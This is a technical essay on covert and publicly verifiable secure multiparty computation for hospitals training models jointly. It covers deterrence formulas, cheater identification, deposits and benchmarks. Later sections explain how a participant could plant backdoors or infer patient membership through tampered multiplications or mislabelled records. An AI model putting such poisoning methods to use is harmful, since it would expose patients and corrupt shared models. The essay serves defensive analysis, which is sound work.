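If a hospital tampers with a joint computation and the final check fails, the consequences for the hospital depend on the protocol. In VerifyTL, as in SPDZ, the run stops, but if there are three or more participants, the honest ones cannot tell who cheated. A protocol with identifiable abort lets the honest participants agree on at least one cheater, whom they can then expel. A publicly verifiable protocol also gives them a certificate they can use to prove the cheating to outsiders, such as a judge or a future partner.

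Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), argue that Aumann and Lindell's model deters cheaters less than it seems to. If Bob catches Alice cheating, her reputation suffers only with Bob. He cannot convince anyone else, because he could have made up the whole exchange to frame her. Asharov and Orlandi worry most about unequal partners, such as a powerful company and a private citizen who would have no evidence to take to court. A small clinic that caught a large hospital chain cheating would be in much the same position.

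### When honesty pays

Asharov and Orlandi describe a participant's decision with three payoffs: Uc for successful cheating, Uh for honesty and Uf for being caught. They assume that Uc is the highest and Uf the lowest. A cheater gets Uf with probability ε and Uc otherwise, so on average it gets

ε · Uf + (1 − ε) · Uc.

Honesty pays better when this is less than Uh, which means that

ε > (Uc − Uh) / (Uc − Uf).

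Suppose successful cheating is worth 10 to a hospital and honest participation 4. If being caught yields 0, the detection probability ε must exceed 6/10, or 0.6, to deter cheating. If public exposure lowers that payoff to −20, ε need only exceed 6/30, or 0.2. A spot check that runs several copies of a computation and opens all but one would need three copies in the first case and two in the second. Asharov and Orlandi therefore expect public verifiability to make protocols faster overall, despite the small amount of extra work.

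The result depends heavily on what the data are worth to the cheater. The table keeps the payoff for honesty at 4.

| Payoff for successful cheating | Payoff when caught | ε must exceed | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10 | −20 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.96 | 26 |
| 100 | −20 | 0.8 | 6 |

The other participants can't observe these payoffs, so they have to guess them. Asharov and Orlandi believe that people fear public humiliation and legal consequences so much that a small ε will deter them from cheating, but they have no data on real participants.

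The condition also assumes that a cheater would rather be honest than be caught. A hospital that joined a rival consortium to wreck it might prefer a failed run to a successful one. If a failed run is worth 5 to it and honesty is worth 4, the formula gives 6/5, which is higher than any probability can be. Raising ε would not deter this hospital, but identifying it might, because exposure would lower its payoff from a failed run.

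### Agreeing on who cheated

A participant can detect a false message and still blame the wrong party. *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* (Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi, 2022) identifies this flaw in a 2008 protocol by Goyal, Mohassel and Smith. Suppose hospital C sends hospital B a malformed message. B follows the protocol, but its next message to hospital A depends on what C sent, so that message is wrong too. When A later compares B's message with the correct one, A accuses B, while B accuses C.

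To identify the cheater, the hospitals need to know what everyone received as well as sent. *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, 2024) has the parties commit to their random numbers in advance and sign every message. If the run fails, they reveal the random numbers and replay it. B can then show C's signed message, and everyone can see that C was the first to deviate.

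Opening the random numbers is safe in the offline phase, which uses no private data, but in the online phase it could expose a hospital's records. Baum and colleagues avoid this by dividing the online work into steps in which only one party, the sender, has a private input. If such a step fails, the receivers open their random numbers but the sender does not. An honest receiver can prove that it followed the protocol, so if all the receivers do, the sender must have cheated.

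Identifying the culprit limits sabotage, because the others can exclude that party when they restart. If three of ten hospitals are corrupted, they can ruin at most three runs before the honest ones expel them all. With anonymous aborts, a single corrupted hospital could ruin every run.

Scholl and colleagues point out that covert security isn't strictly weaker than malicious security as cryptographers usually define it for a dishonest majority, because most malicious-secure protocols for this setting do not identify cheaters. Under such a protocol, a cheater gains nothing by tampering but has little reason not to try, because it won't be identified. According to Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, the known methods for identifying cheaters are substantially slower than protocols with anonymous aborts.

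The protocol in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) goes further by identifying every cheating server and continuing without a restart. The honest servers recover a cheater's share with the help of a third party, which must follow the protocol. The tests used only models that were already trained, so the method has not yet been tested on training.

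### Proof that outsiders can check

Signing every message may look like enough to convince a judge, but Asharov and Orlandi give three reasons why it is not.

A cheater can leave before it incriminates itself. In the spot check with two encrypted circuits, suppose the second circuit is faulty and the evaluator asks to inspect it. The builder can disconnect, leaving the evaluator with good reason to be suspicious but no signed proof.

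The evidence may also contain the victim's secrets. Suppose Alice encrypts her data with her own key, and Bob later sends a signed answer encrypted with the same key. To show a judge that the answer is wrong, Alice has to publish the decryption key, which Bob can then use to read her data.

Finally, a dishonest Alice might be able to frame Bob. If she can find a different key that turns his honest, signed answer into nonsense, she can give that key to the judge.

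Asharov and Orlandi's solution is signed oblivious transfer. The receiver still secretly picks one of the sender's two messages, but it also gets the sender's signature on that message and on its position, 1 or 2.

The builder must now supply the material to open both circuits before it knows which one the evaluator will inspect. If the evaluator chooses circuit 2 and the opening doesn't match, the evaluator already has the signed evidence. The builder could refuse to take part in the transfer, but it would have to decide without knowing whether the evaluator would catch it.

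The signature must include the position. Otherwise, the builder could supply the good opening of circuit 1 twice, and the judge would see a valid opening with no evidence that the evaluator had asked for circuit 2. The receiver must also be sure that both messages carry valid signatures, even though it sees only one, because the builder could otherwise sign only the good opening.

The formal definition adds two procedures to the protocol. One lets an honest party that detects cheating make a certificate from everything it has seen, and the other lets anyone check the certificate without contacting the participants. The definition requires that a genuine certificate always identifies a cheater and that nobody can forge one against an honest party. It also requires the honest party to send the certificate to the cheater, so the security proof has to show that the certificate reveals nothing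 about the honest party's data.

### From two parties to many

*Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, 2020) presents compilers, which are general methods for turning one kind of protocol into another. The simpler compiler takes any semi-honest two-party protocol without private inputs, such as one for preparing multiplication triples. Two hospitals could use it with ten copies of such a protocol as follows.

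1. Each hospital picks a random seed for each copy. The seeds determine all its random choices, and each hospital also contributes to the other's randomness so that neither can rig it.
2. Each obtains four of the other's seeds by oblivious transfer, so neither knows which copies the other will check.
3. They run all ten copies and sign the records of the copies and of the transfers.
4. Each hospital replays the four copies it can check. If the other's messages don't match its seed, it publishes a certificate.
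5. If both are satisfied, they reveal which copies they checked and use one that neither of them did.

If one hospital cheats in one copy, the other catches it with probability 4/10. With more copies, this probability, ε, approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, because each hospital must check fewer than half of the copies. A hospital that notices cheating early still continues to the end, since it needs the other hospital's signature as evidence. Continuing is safe because the protocol uses no private data. To convince a judge, the accuser reveals the random numbers it used in the transfer. The judge can use them to recover the accused hospital's seed and replay the disputed copy.

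The other compiler handles private inputs. Each hospital splits its input into shares and plays several virtual participants, each holding one share. The other hospital secretly watches some of them. If it watches two out of three, it catches a false message from any one of them with probability 2/3, but it can't recover the input without the third share.

Damgård and colleagues only sketch a version for more than two parties, in which each hospital watches one virtual participant of every other hospital. Its deterrent effect weakens as more hospitals collude. By their formula, if six of ten hospitals are corrupted, the honest ones catch a single falsified virtual participant 46% of the time, but if nine are corrupted, the rate falls to 10%. Scholl and colleagues doubt that such protocols would be faster than existing malicious-secure ones.

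Extending the simpler compiler to many parties is difficult because the parties choose separately which copies to check. Suppose five parties run six copies and each checks five of them. They can use the result only if all five leave the same copy unchecked, which happens on average once in 1,296 (6⁴) attempts. If each party checks only one copy, at least one copy always remains unchecked, but ε falls to 1/6.

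*Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) solves this by having all the parties check the same copies.

| Parties | Copies | ε with one shared choice | ε with separate choices | Average attempts to match the shared choice's ε with separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 4/10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 100 |
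| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1,296 |

If the parties choose together which copies to open, a cheater can again leave once it learns which copies the others will open. Faust and colleagues prevent this with time-lock encryption, which anyone can decrypt, but only after a certain amount of computing time. Decryption in their version requires repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't speed it up.

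With five copies, the compiler works like this.

1. The parties commit to their seeds for all five copies.
2. They run the five copies, and everyone receives every message.
3. They use a malicious-secure protocol to choose at random which copy to keep. This protocol puts the choice, together with the seeds for the other four copies, into a time-lock puzzle without showing them to anyone.
4. Everyone signs the puzzle, the commitments and the messages.
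5. They ask the malicious-secure protocol to reveal the contents of the puzzle, replay the four copies and compare the messages.
6. If anyone refuses to cooperate at this point, the honest parties solve the puzzle and get the seeds anyway.

A cheater has to sign before it can solve the puzzle, so it cannot base its decision to leave on whether the others will catch it. Solving the puzzle therefore needs to take only slightly longer than two rounds of communication. If everyone cooperates, nobody has to solve it unless they need a certificate. With five copies, ε is 4/5 regardless of the number of parties.

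The method requires someone to generate the product of the two primes without keeping the primes, since anyone who knew them could solve the puzzles immediately. A party that leaves before signing stops the run, and the others get neither a certificate nor an agreed culprit. Scholl and colleagues independently developed a similar compiler in which each party makes its own puzzle, and they accept the same kind of anonymous abort. They write that to prove to an outsider that a party failed to send a message, the others would probably have to publish the whole transcript.

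If most participants are honest, puzzles are unnecessary. In *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC*, Attema, Dunning and colleagues (2022) split the necessary secrets among the participants, so that the honest ones can recover them when a cheater leaves. They report orders of magnitude less overhead for the same ε.

Parties can also check one another's work after a run. In Pankova and Laud's *Verifiable Computation in Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (2015), the parties commit to their inputs and random numbers and sign their messages. Afterwards, each proves that its messages followed from those commitments. The honest parties identify everyone who deviated, with only a negligible chance of missing someone, and never blame one another. But by then everyone already has the output, including the cheater.

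### What the certificates cover in training

The compilers with time-lock puzzles work only for protocols without private inputs. In joint training, they can protect the preparation of multiplication triples, and the parties can then train with SPDZ's maliciously secure online phase. Scholl and colleagues note that the combination still counts as publicly verifiable, since tampering in the online phase only causes an abort.

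"Publicly verifiable" covers less than a hospital might expect. The other parties may get a certificate against C if it falsifies a triple, but if it alters an opened value during training, SPDZ aborts anonymously, so they get no certificate and cannot agree on who cheated. The definition allows this because the tampering has failed. A consortium that wants to punish saboteurs would also need identifiable abort in the online phase.

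*MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025) presents a protocol that publicly identifies a cheating server when clients give their data to separate servers. One application is secure aggregation, which adds up private numbers from many clients, as federated learning does with model updates. In this application, the protocol was up to 18% faster than SPDZ in the online phase and more than twice as efficient offline. Exposing a cheating server therefore seems feasible in this part of federated learning, but the method does not show whether the clients trained honestly.

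### Many chances to cheat

A long training run gives a party many opportunities to cheat, but the others may catch it each time. If they catch each cheat independently with probability ε, then q cheats all go unnoticed with probability (1 − ε)^q. When ε is 0.2, one cheat goes unnoticed 80% of the time and ten go unnoticed 11% of the time. If a backdoor required errors in 50 separately checked steps, the chance of planting it unnoticed at the same ε would be about 1 in 70,000.

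A data thief may need only one success. If the inputs to one step are complete patient records and ε is 0.2, even the strong formulation leaves the thief an 80% chance of getting them on the first attempt, and it can follow the protocol from then on. Later checks would not recover the records or reveal the theft. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a paper on deterring collusion, similarly argues that in repeated games the penalty has to deter the first leak, because a leak is irreversible.

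q is the number of separate checks, however many false numbers C submits. Suppose the hospitals prepare all the triples for a training run in five large copies and keep one. C can put a million faulty triples into a single copy and still escape with probability 1/5. Dividing the preparation into 50 separately checked batches would defeat an attack that needs faults in every batch, but it wouldn't help against a thief that needs faults in only one.

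Future cooperation can strengthen the deterrent. Suppose the hospitals plan 20 training runs, each worth 4 to an honest participant, and expel any cheater they catch. A hospital that cheats successfully in the first run and then behaves honestly gets 10 + 19 × 4 = 86. If it is honest throughout, it gets 80, and if the others catch it in the first run, it gets 0. By Asharov and Orlandi's condition, ε only has to exceed 6/86, or about 0.07. In the last run, though, the hospital has no future benefits to lose, so the threshold is 0.6 again. The same threshold applies to a participant that joins for only one run.

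### Cheaters with little to lose

Reputation matters even less to a participant that can discard its digital identity and create a new one. For this reason, Faust, Hazay and colleagues argue in *Financially Backed Covert Security* (2022) that publicly verifiable protocols are insufficient on the internet. They require every participant to pay a deposit to a trusted judge before the run. Honest parties always get their deposits back, but if an honest party detects cheating, at least one corrupted party loses its deposit.

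The payoff condition sets the minimum deposit. Suppose successful cheating is worth 100, honesty is worth 4, and a caught cheater loses only its deposit. With ε at 0.8, the deposit must be more than 20. With ε at 0.5, it must be more than 92, nearly as much as the stolen data are worth. A small clinic might not be able to afford a deposit that large, even if it did not intend to cheat.

Faust and colleagues implement the judge as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and transfer money. Users pay for every instruction, so replaying a whole protocol would be far too expensive. Instead, the parties commit to their internal state after each round, and the judge recomputes only one message. If the parties have no agreed record of the messages, the accuser and the accused search for the first message they disagree about, halving the possibilities at each step. For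 a million messages, this takes about 20 steps.

Deposits deter cheating only if someone can confiscate them. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes an attack on blockchains by validators, who maintain the ledger and would lose their deposits for cheating. If enough of them cooperate, they can block the penalties until they have withdrawn their money. The attack works because validators enforce the same penalties they would have to pay. A training consortium that ran its own ledger might have the same weakness, which Faust and colleagues rule out by assuming that nobody can corrupt the judge or the ledger.

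A state intelligence service may not mind losing a deposit, and it can take part through a front company it is willing to sacrifice. If a set of records is worth 10,000 to the service, behaving honestly is worth 4 and being caught is worth −20, a spot check would need 418 copies to deter it. A protocol in which cheating fails makes more sense against such an opponent.

Hackers are even harder to deter, because the hospital they break into is punished instead. If they control its computer, they can probably sign messages with its key, and the certificate will then identify the hospital, since it proves only which key signed a false message and not who used the key. A penalty might still encourage hospitals to protect their systems. *Too Late to Slash* accepts that penalties may be useful for honest but careless participants, and mentions that validators often lose deposits through mistakes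 such as running several programs with the same key.

### Penalties and proofs for training in 2026

Recent systems apply deposits to machine learning, usually with a simpler relationship between the participants. In *OVIG* (2026), a model owner pays a provider to do the training. A committee checks a sample of the training intervals, and a provider that fails loses at least enough of its deposit to cover the committee's fee. If the chance of detection is above a threshold, the owner can set the reward and deposit so that honest training pays best. Asharov and Orlandi make essentially the same argument, but with reputation instead of money.

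*SettleFL* (2026) uses penalties in federated learning. The first incorrect commitment or false accusation starts a dispute, after which the system confiscates deposits, distributes the final rewards and ends the training. The paper therefore treats cheating as a single decision, even though training lasts many rounds. It also analyses each participant's incentives separately, on the grounds that participants deal only with the central aggregator, so it offers little insight into hospitals that collude.

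*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers repeated cheating, but by operators that run trained models. The size of the penalty depends on the operator's record and its current deposit. A clean audit makes the operator look more trustworthy, while a round without an audit provides no new information.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training rely less on deterrence, because a party that trained incorrectly cannot produce a valid proof. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The trainer publishes a commitment to its dataset, then proves that it obtained the model from that dataset with the agreed algorithm, without revealing the dataset or the model. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype these proofs.

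In joint training, no participant has all the data, so none could alone produce an ordinary proof for the whole run. In federated learning, each hospital could in principle prove that it had trained correctly on its own records. That proof would cover only the dataset the hospital had committed to, and *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly does not address attacks in which the trainer forges that dataset.

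## What stronger protection costs

Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert model partly because malicious-secure protocols were slow in 2007. Both kinds of protocol have become faster since, but malicious-secure protocols have improved more. In a 2020 benchmark of training under all three threat models, the fastest malicious-secure protocol took less time than both covert protocols.

### Opening all but one circuit

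In Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol, the builder sends ℓ encrypted circuits and the evaluator asks the builder to open all but one, a technique called cut-and-choose. A builder that includes one faulty circuit goes undetected with probability 1/ℓ. The builder can also cheat in another way that opening circuits doesn't reveal.

For each bit of its input, the evaluator uses oblivious transfer to get one of two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. As in the earlier example of a broken key, the builder could spoil the key for 0 and learn the bit from whether the evaluator complains.

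The evaluator therefore splits each input bit into m random bits, with an odd number of 1s if the input bit is 1 and an even number if it is 0. The circuit then recombines them. Any m − 1 of these bits are uniformly random, so the builder learns nothing unless it tampers with the keys for all m. Suppose m is 3 and the builder breaks all three keys for 0. If the input bit is 1, the evaluator chooses 111, 100, 010 or 001 with equal probability, and only 111 avoids a broken key. If the input bit is 0, every possible choice contains a 0. The evaluator therefore catches the builder with probability at least 3/4, and in general at least 1 − 2^(1−m).

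Together, the two checks give a deterrence factor of

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With ℓ = m = 3, this is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ℓ = m = 10, it is 9/10 × 511/512, or about 0.898.

| Circuits sent (ℓ) | Oblivious transfers per input bit (m) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 102 | 14 | 0.99 |

For a long computation, raising ℓ adds more traffic than raising m, because traffic grows in proportion to ℓ times the size of the circuit. Raising m affects only the inputs. An evaluator with 1,000 input bits needs 3,000 transfers when m is 3 and 10,000 when m is 10, however long the computation is.

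The malicious-secure protocols of the time needed much more computation or communication than three circuits did. One used slow public-key cryptography for every gate of the circuit. In another, the traffic grew with a security parameter that had to be at least 680, although its designers hoped to reduce this to 160.

Early measurements showed a similar gap. Cryptographers often test MPC on AES, a standard cipher, with one party holding the key and the other the message. *Implementing AES via an Actively/Covertly Secure Dishonest-Majority MPC Protocol* (Damgård, Keller and colleagues, 2012) lists the times from the first such test, which used Yao's encrypted circuits. Encrypting one block took 7 seconds with semi-honest security, 95 seconds with covert security and 19 minutes with malicious security. By 2012, another group had reduced the malicious-secure time to 1 second, much faster than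 covert security had been a few years earlier, although its test left out the step that expands the key.

### Sending seeds instead of circuits

Most of the circuits in a cut-and-choose protocol are used only for inspection, so sending them in full is wasteful. In the two-party protocol from *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries* (Goyal, Mohassel and Smith), the builder generates each circuit from a short random seed and at first sends only a hash, a short fingerprint of the circuit. To open a circuit for inspection, the builder sends the seed, and the evaluator rebuilds the circuit and checks that its hash matches the one sent earlier. The builder sends in full only the circuit used for the computation.

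If a circuit takes up 100 megabytes, sending ten would take a gigabyte. With seeds, the parties send about 100 megabytes plus ten hashes and nine seeds, which are tiny. A higher ε therefore adds almost nothing to the traffic. It still adds computation, since the builder has to make all ten circuits and the evaluator has to rebuild nine. The same technique also reduces the traffic of malicious-secure protocols that use cut-and-choose.

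Goyal and colleagues also designed a covert protocol for many parties with a dishonest majority, in which Scholl and colleagues later found a flaw in how the parties assign blame. Raising ε increases this protocol's traffic substantially. For ε = 1 − 1/t, traffic grows in proportion to t and to the cube of the number of parties. Raising ε from 1/2 to 9/10 therefore multiplies traffic by five, and going from five parties to ten multiplies it by eight.

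### Covert preparation for SPDZ

Most of the work in SPDZ is in the offline phase, so a weaker guarantee might save the most work there. The parties exchange encrypted random numbers, and each proves in zero knowledge that its encryptions are well formed. A single proof exposes a bad encryption only half the time. The malicious-secure version therefore combines 40 proofs, which reduces a cheater's chance of escaping detection to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. It also requires every party to check the proofs of all the others.

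Damgård and colleagues made a covert version by dropping both precautions. Each party gives single proofs and checks those of only one other party, chosen at random. With n parties, an honest party picks a given cheater with probability 1/(n − 1) and then exposes it with probability 1/2, so ε is 1/(2(n − 1)).

The tests ran on a local network, with arithmetic modulo a 64-bit prime.

| Parties | Covert, milliseconds per triple | Malicious, milliseconds per triple | Speed-up | ε of the covert version |
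|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 2.8 times | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 3.7 times | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 5.2 times | 1/8 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 23.1 | 8.9 times | 1/18 |

The speed-up is largest where the deterrent is weakest. With ten parties, the guaranteed chance of catching a cheater is only about 6% (ε = 1/18). In the earlier example, successful cheating was worth 10 to a hospital and honesty was worth 4. At this ε, honesty is the better choice for the hospital only if being caught is worth less than −98.

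The 6% is a worst case, in which nine of the ten parties collude and only one is checking. If a single party cheats, nine honest parties each choose one party to check. At least one of them picks the cheater 65% of the time, so the cheating is detected about a third of the time.

However, the covert version as described seems open to a simple attack. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier normally issues a random challenge, but here the prover computes the challenge by hashing its own message. A single false proof has a one-in-two chance of passing, so a cheater can keep generating proofs in private until one passes, which would take two attempts on average. With 40 combined proofs, it would take about a trillion.

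*Practical Covertly Secure MPC for Dishonest Majority* (Damgård, Keller and colleagues, 2013) redesigned SPDZ with cut-and-choose proofs for both covert and malicious security. By 2018, cryptographers had found that the simpler kind of proof from the original SPDZ could provide malicious security faster than the 2013 proofs provided covert security. *MP-SPDZ* (Keller, 2020), a paper on software that runs the same program under many different protocols, describes both the 2013 covert preparation and the original SPDZ's malicious-secure preparation as superseded.

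### Shorter tags

A covert protocol can also save work on the tags. A party that alters a value must guess a key to avoid detection, and a shorter key is easier to guess but takes less work to use. In the part of Damgård and colleagues' AES experiments that used eight-bit numbers, a cheater could guess a single tag with probability 1/256. To reduce this to 2⁻⁴⁰, the malicious-secure version needed five tags on every value and used five spare triples to test each triple it kept. The covert version needed one tag per value and one spare triple per test.

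For two parties, the online phase took 0.30 seconds with covert security and 1.35 seconds with malicious security. With 40-bit numbers, which need only one tag, the malicious-secure version took 0.48 seconds. When each version used its best number size, covert security therefore reduced the time by a little over a third, rather than by more than three-quarters. Preparation took much longer than the online phase, at 1 minute 42 seconds for the covert version and 13 minutes 18 seconds for the malicious-secure one.

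*Putting the Online Phase on a Diet* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2023) shortens the tags in TinyOT, a two-party protocol for computing on single bits. With a t-bit tag, the honest party detects tampering with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, which is 1/2 for one bit and 7/8 for three. The parties create the tags in the offline phase, so shorter tags reduce the traffic in that phase, by at least 35% for detection rates up to 7/8. Training needs much larger numbers than single bits, so tags may account for less of the traffic and the saving could be smaller.

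Tags also help to explain why malicious security caught up with covert security in efficiency. Each extra bit in a tag halves a cheater's chance of escaping detection, whereas a spot check that opens all copies but one needs twice as many copies to do the same. A detection rate of 1,023/1,024 takes 1,024 copies or a ten-bit tag. A three-bit tag gives a detection rate of 7/8, and adding only 37 bits to it cuts the chance of undetected cheating to 2⁻⁴⁰.

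### The three models on one training task

Keller measured the training of a small logistic regression under all three threat models. Training made one pass through 1,280 examples with 10 features each, which took more than a million multiplications. The machines were close together in one data centre. Each row gives the range across the protocols tested.

| Security | Parties | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
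| Semi-honest | 2, one corrupted | 28 to 540 seconds | 2.4 to 41.4 gigabytes |
| Covert | 2, one corrupted | 1,174 to 3,709 seconds | 15.6 to 27.1 gigabytes |
| Malicious | 2, one corrupted | 973 to 2,337 seconds | 109.2 to 225.7 gigabytes |
| Semi-honest | 3, one corrupted | 0.6 to 5.3 seconds | 0.06 to 0.49 gigabytes |
| Malicious | 3, one corrupted | 11 to 18 seconds | 0.25 to 1.9 gigabytes |

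The fastest malicious-secure protocol for two parties, SPDZ2k, took 973 seconds, less than either covert protocol. The covert protocols in this test use malicious-secure preparation, and only their encryption key generation is covert, because the software had no malicious-secure way to do it. They therefore take few of the shortcuts that make the covert model attractive. They also rely on homomorphic encryption, while the malicious-secure protocols rely on oblivious transfer, so the times partly reflect the difference between those two techniques and don't show that covert security is inherently slower.

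The covert protocols do send much less data. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, 109.2 gigabytes would take almost two and a half hours to send, and 15.6 gigabytes would take about 21 minutes. The covert protocol might therefore be faster between hospitals in different cities, even though it was slower inside a data centre.

The malicious-secure protocol SPDZ2k took 35 times as long as its semi-honest counterpart on the same task. If the time grows in proportion to the data, ten passes through 100,000 examples would take about six hours with the semi-honest protocol and almost nine days with SPDZ2k.

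The assumed number of corrupted parties makes an even bigger difference. With three parties, of whom at most one is corrupted, malicious-secure training took as little as 11 seconds, less than half the time of the fastest semi-honest protocol for two parties. Two hospitals that could find a third organisation to take part would get protection against tampering with very little training time, but only if they were confident that no two of the three would collude. De Viti and colleagues recommend using the fewest parties that the threat model allows, because time and traffic often grow faster than the number of parties.

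More recent comparisons don't show how much a covert protocol would save today. The 2025 benchmarks of De Viti and colleagues test only semi-honest and malicious protocols, and they cover comparison, sorting, inner products and matrix multiplication but not training. The comparison of robustness checks mentioned earlier, in which malicious security tripled the running time, also doesn't include a covert protocol. *Getting Started*, the current documentation for MP-SPDZ, the software Keller used, lists two covert protocols, CowGear and ChaiGear, but none for arithmetic on ordinary computer integers. A consortium could use MP-SPDZ to measure its own training task under the semi-honest, covert and malicious models, but it would face the same problem of what "covert" covers.

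Other ways to save time don't weaken the guarantee. Helen's specialised algorithm was up to 20,000 times as fast as gradient descent in SPDZ, a larger speedup than any of the covert protocols here achieve. VerifyTL restricts the secure computation to a single mixing step, so the whole run can stay manageable even when the tag check makes that step take three times as long. De Viti and colleagues also suggest doing the preparation while machines are idle. A hospital that trains once a month could make its triples overnight and would hardly notice that they took nine times as long.

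### Checking only part of the training

Jagielski and colleagues show how to attack semi-honest training, then suggest that something less than full malicious security might stop their attacks. They propose protecting only the model's final activation function (the sigmoid or, with more than two classes, the softmax). Several of the attacks make this function return an absurd value, which magnifies the influence of one record. Training computes the function only once per example, however many weights the model has, and in one existing system the softmax takes less than 1% of the computing time. Even if malicious security made this step 35 times slower, training would take only about a third longer.

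Jagielski and colleagues expect protecting the final function to completely stop their attacks on membership and fairness, as well as their method of amplifying poisoned data. That seems slightly too strong for fairness, because one of their attacks on neural networks removes a state's records from training by tampering with earlier layers, which a protected final function would not prevent. The damage from that attack was fairly even, however, at 3.6 percentage points for the targeted state and 2.9 for the others.

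A protected sigmoid would also accept a tampered score. If an attacker added a large number to the score beforehand, the sigmoid would correctly return almost 1. It could never return 10,000, the scaling factor in the attack that reconstructed training images, so the protection would limit how much an attacker could magnify a record but would not guarantee a correct result.

Backdoors need a different defence because the attacker plants them by altering multiplications throughout training. Here the suggestion is to check a random fraction α of the multiplications. If the attacker alters p products, it escapes with probability (1 − α)^p. The backdoor attacks on clothing images altered about 1.5 million products. If the parties checked 2 in every 100,000, they would check about 30 of the altered ones on average, and the attacker would escape with probability

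(1 − 0.00002)^1,500,000 ≈ e⁻³⁰,

or about one in ten trillion.

Nobody knows how to build such a check. Jagielski and colleagues write that the obvious designs either save no work or let the attacker find out in advance which multiplications the others will check. They also did not try to keep the number of altered products low, and they warn that an attacker could probably succeed with orders of magnitude fewer.

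| Altered products | Chance of catching the attacker with α = 0.002% | Share to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | Almost certain | 0.00015% |
| 15,000 | 26% | 0.015% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 0.15% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 14% |

An attacker that reduced its changes a thousandfold would almost always escape the original check, but the parties could restore a 90% chance of detection by checking about one multiplication in 650. That might still be much less work than checking them all.

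A random check of this kind would still fall short of covert security with a high deterrence factor, because Aumann and Lindell's definition covers every way of cheating, including altering a single product. A single error can expose another party's input, as in Escudero's example with three numbers, and the check would catch it with probability α, or only 1 in 50,000. The check would therefore not deter a participant that needed to tamper only once, although it would deter one that wanted to plant one of the known backdoors.

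## Honest computation on corrupted data

The protocols described so far check what a participant does with its data, but not whether the data are true. Hospital C could relabel a few of its records before training and then follow the protocol exactly, and every tag, proof and spot check would pass. If relabelling can plant a backdoor or expose another hospital's patients, malicious security arguably protects the wrong thing. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) question the value of cryptographic privacy guarantees for joint training on these grounds.

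### Why false data do not count as cheating

A trusted party would train on C's false records as it would on any others, so C has not cheated under Aumann and Lindell's definition. The definition requires the honest parties to catch a cheater with probability at least ε · p, where p is the probability that the cheating succeeds. For C, p is 0, so the required detection probability is 0 even if ε is 1.

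A covert protocol also cannot go beyond the requirement and accuse C. C sends exactly the messages that an honest hospital with those records would send, so a protocol that accused C would also accuse that honest hospital, which would violate detection accuracy.

Malicious security relies on the same ideal world, so it gives no more protection against corrupted data. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), ten owners shared clothing photographs with a group of servers, which trained a neural network on them. One owner added T-shirt photographs that carried a small mark and were labelled "trousers". The trained model classified every marked T-shirt in the test as trousers, under both a semi-honest three-server protocol and a malicious-secure four-server one. Its overall accuracy was about 84% in both cases.

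A consortium can still change the function the protocol computes, for instance to limit any single owner's influence on the result. Under Chaudhari and colleagues' definition of security, a training protocol must meet the usual ideal-world test, and the model must also predict correctly when up to t of the m owners have poisoned their data.

### What a few false labels can do

A nearest-neighbour classifier illustrates the problem. It finds the k training records most similar to a new record and returns their majority label. Suppose the hospitals use such a classifier to predict relapses, with k set to 3. C knows one patient's record and wants the classifier to predict "no relapse" for that patient, so C submits two copies of the record with that label. The copies are then two of the three nearest records and outvote the third. Predictions for patients with dissimilar records stay the same,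 so the overall accuracy barely changes.

C can instead use three false records to find out whether this patient's real record, with the label "relapse", is in hospital A's data. Tramèr and colleagues describe the method, in which C submits one copy of the patient's record with the correct label, one copy with the wrong label, and a third record that differs very slightly from the patient's and also has the wrong label.

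| | Labels of the three nearest records | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A has the patient's record | Relapse (A), relapse (C), no relapse (C) | Relapse |
| A does not have it | Relapse (C), no relapse (C), no relapse (C's altered copy) | No relapse |

C queries the finished model about the patient and learns from the output whether A treated them. This always works provided no other record is as close as the altered copy.

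False labels have a similar effect on neural networks, even though these don't count votes. If the training data contain several mislabelled copies of a photograph, a correctly labelled copy becomes an outlier, and outliers have a strong influence on a model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, the models were at least 99.98% confident that it showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had also trained on the correctly labelled photograph, and at most 2.4% if they had not.

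In a test on 250 photographs, adding eight mislabelled copies of each raised the share of training photographs that the attacker identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the photographs initially hardest to identify, four copies raised the share from 0.1% to 43%. So a patient who is normally at little risk from membership inference, because their record resembles many others, may lose that protection.

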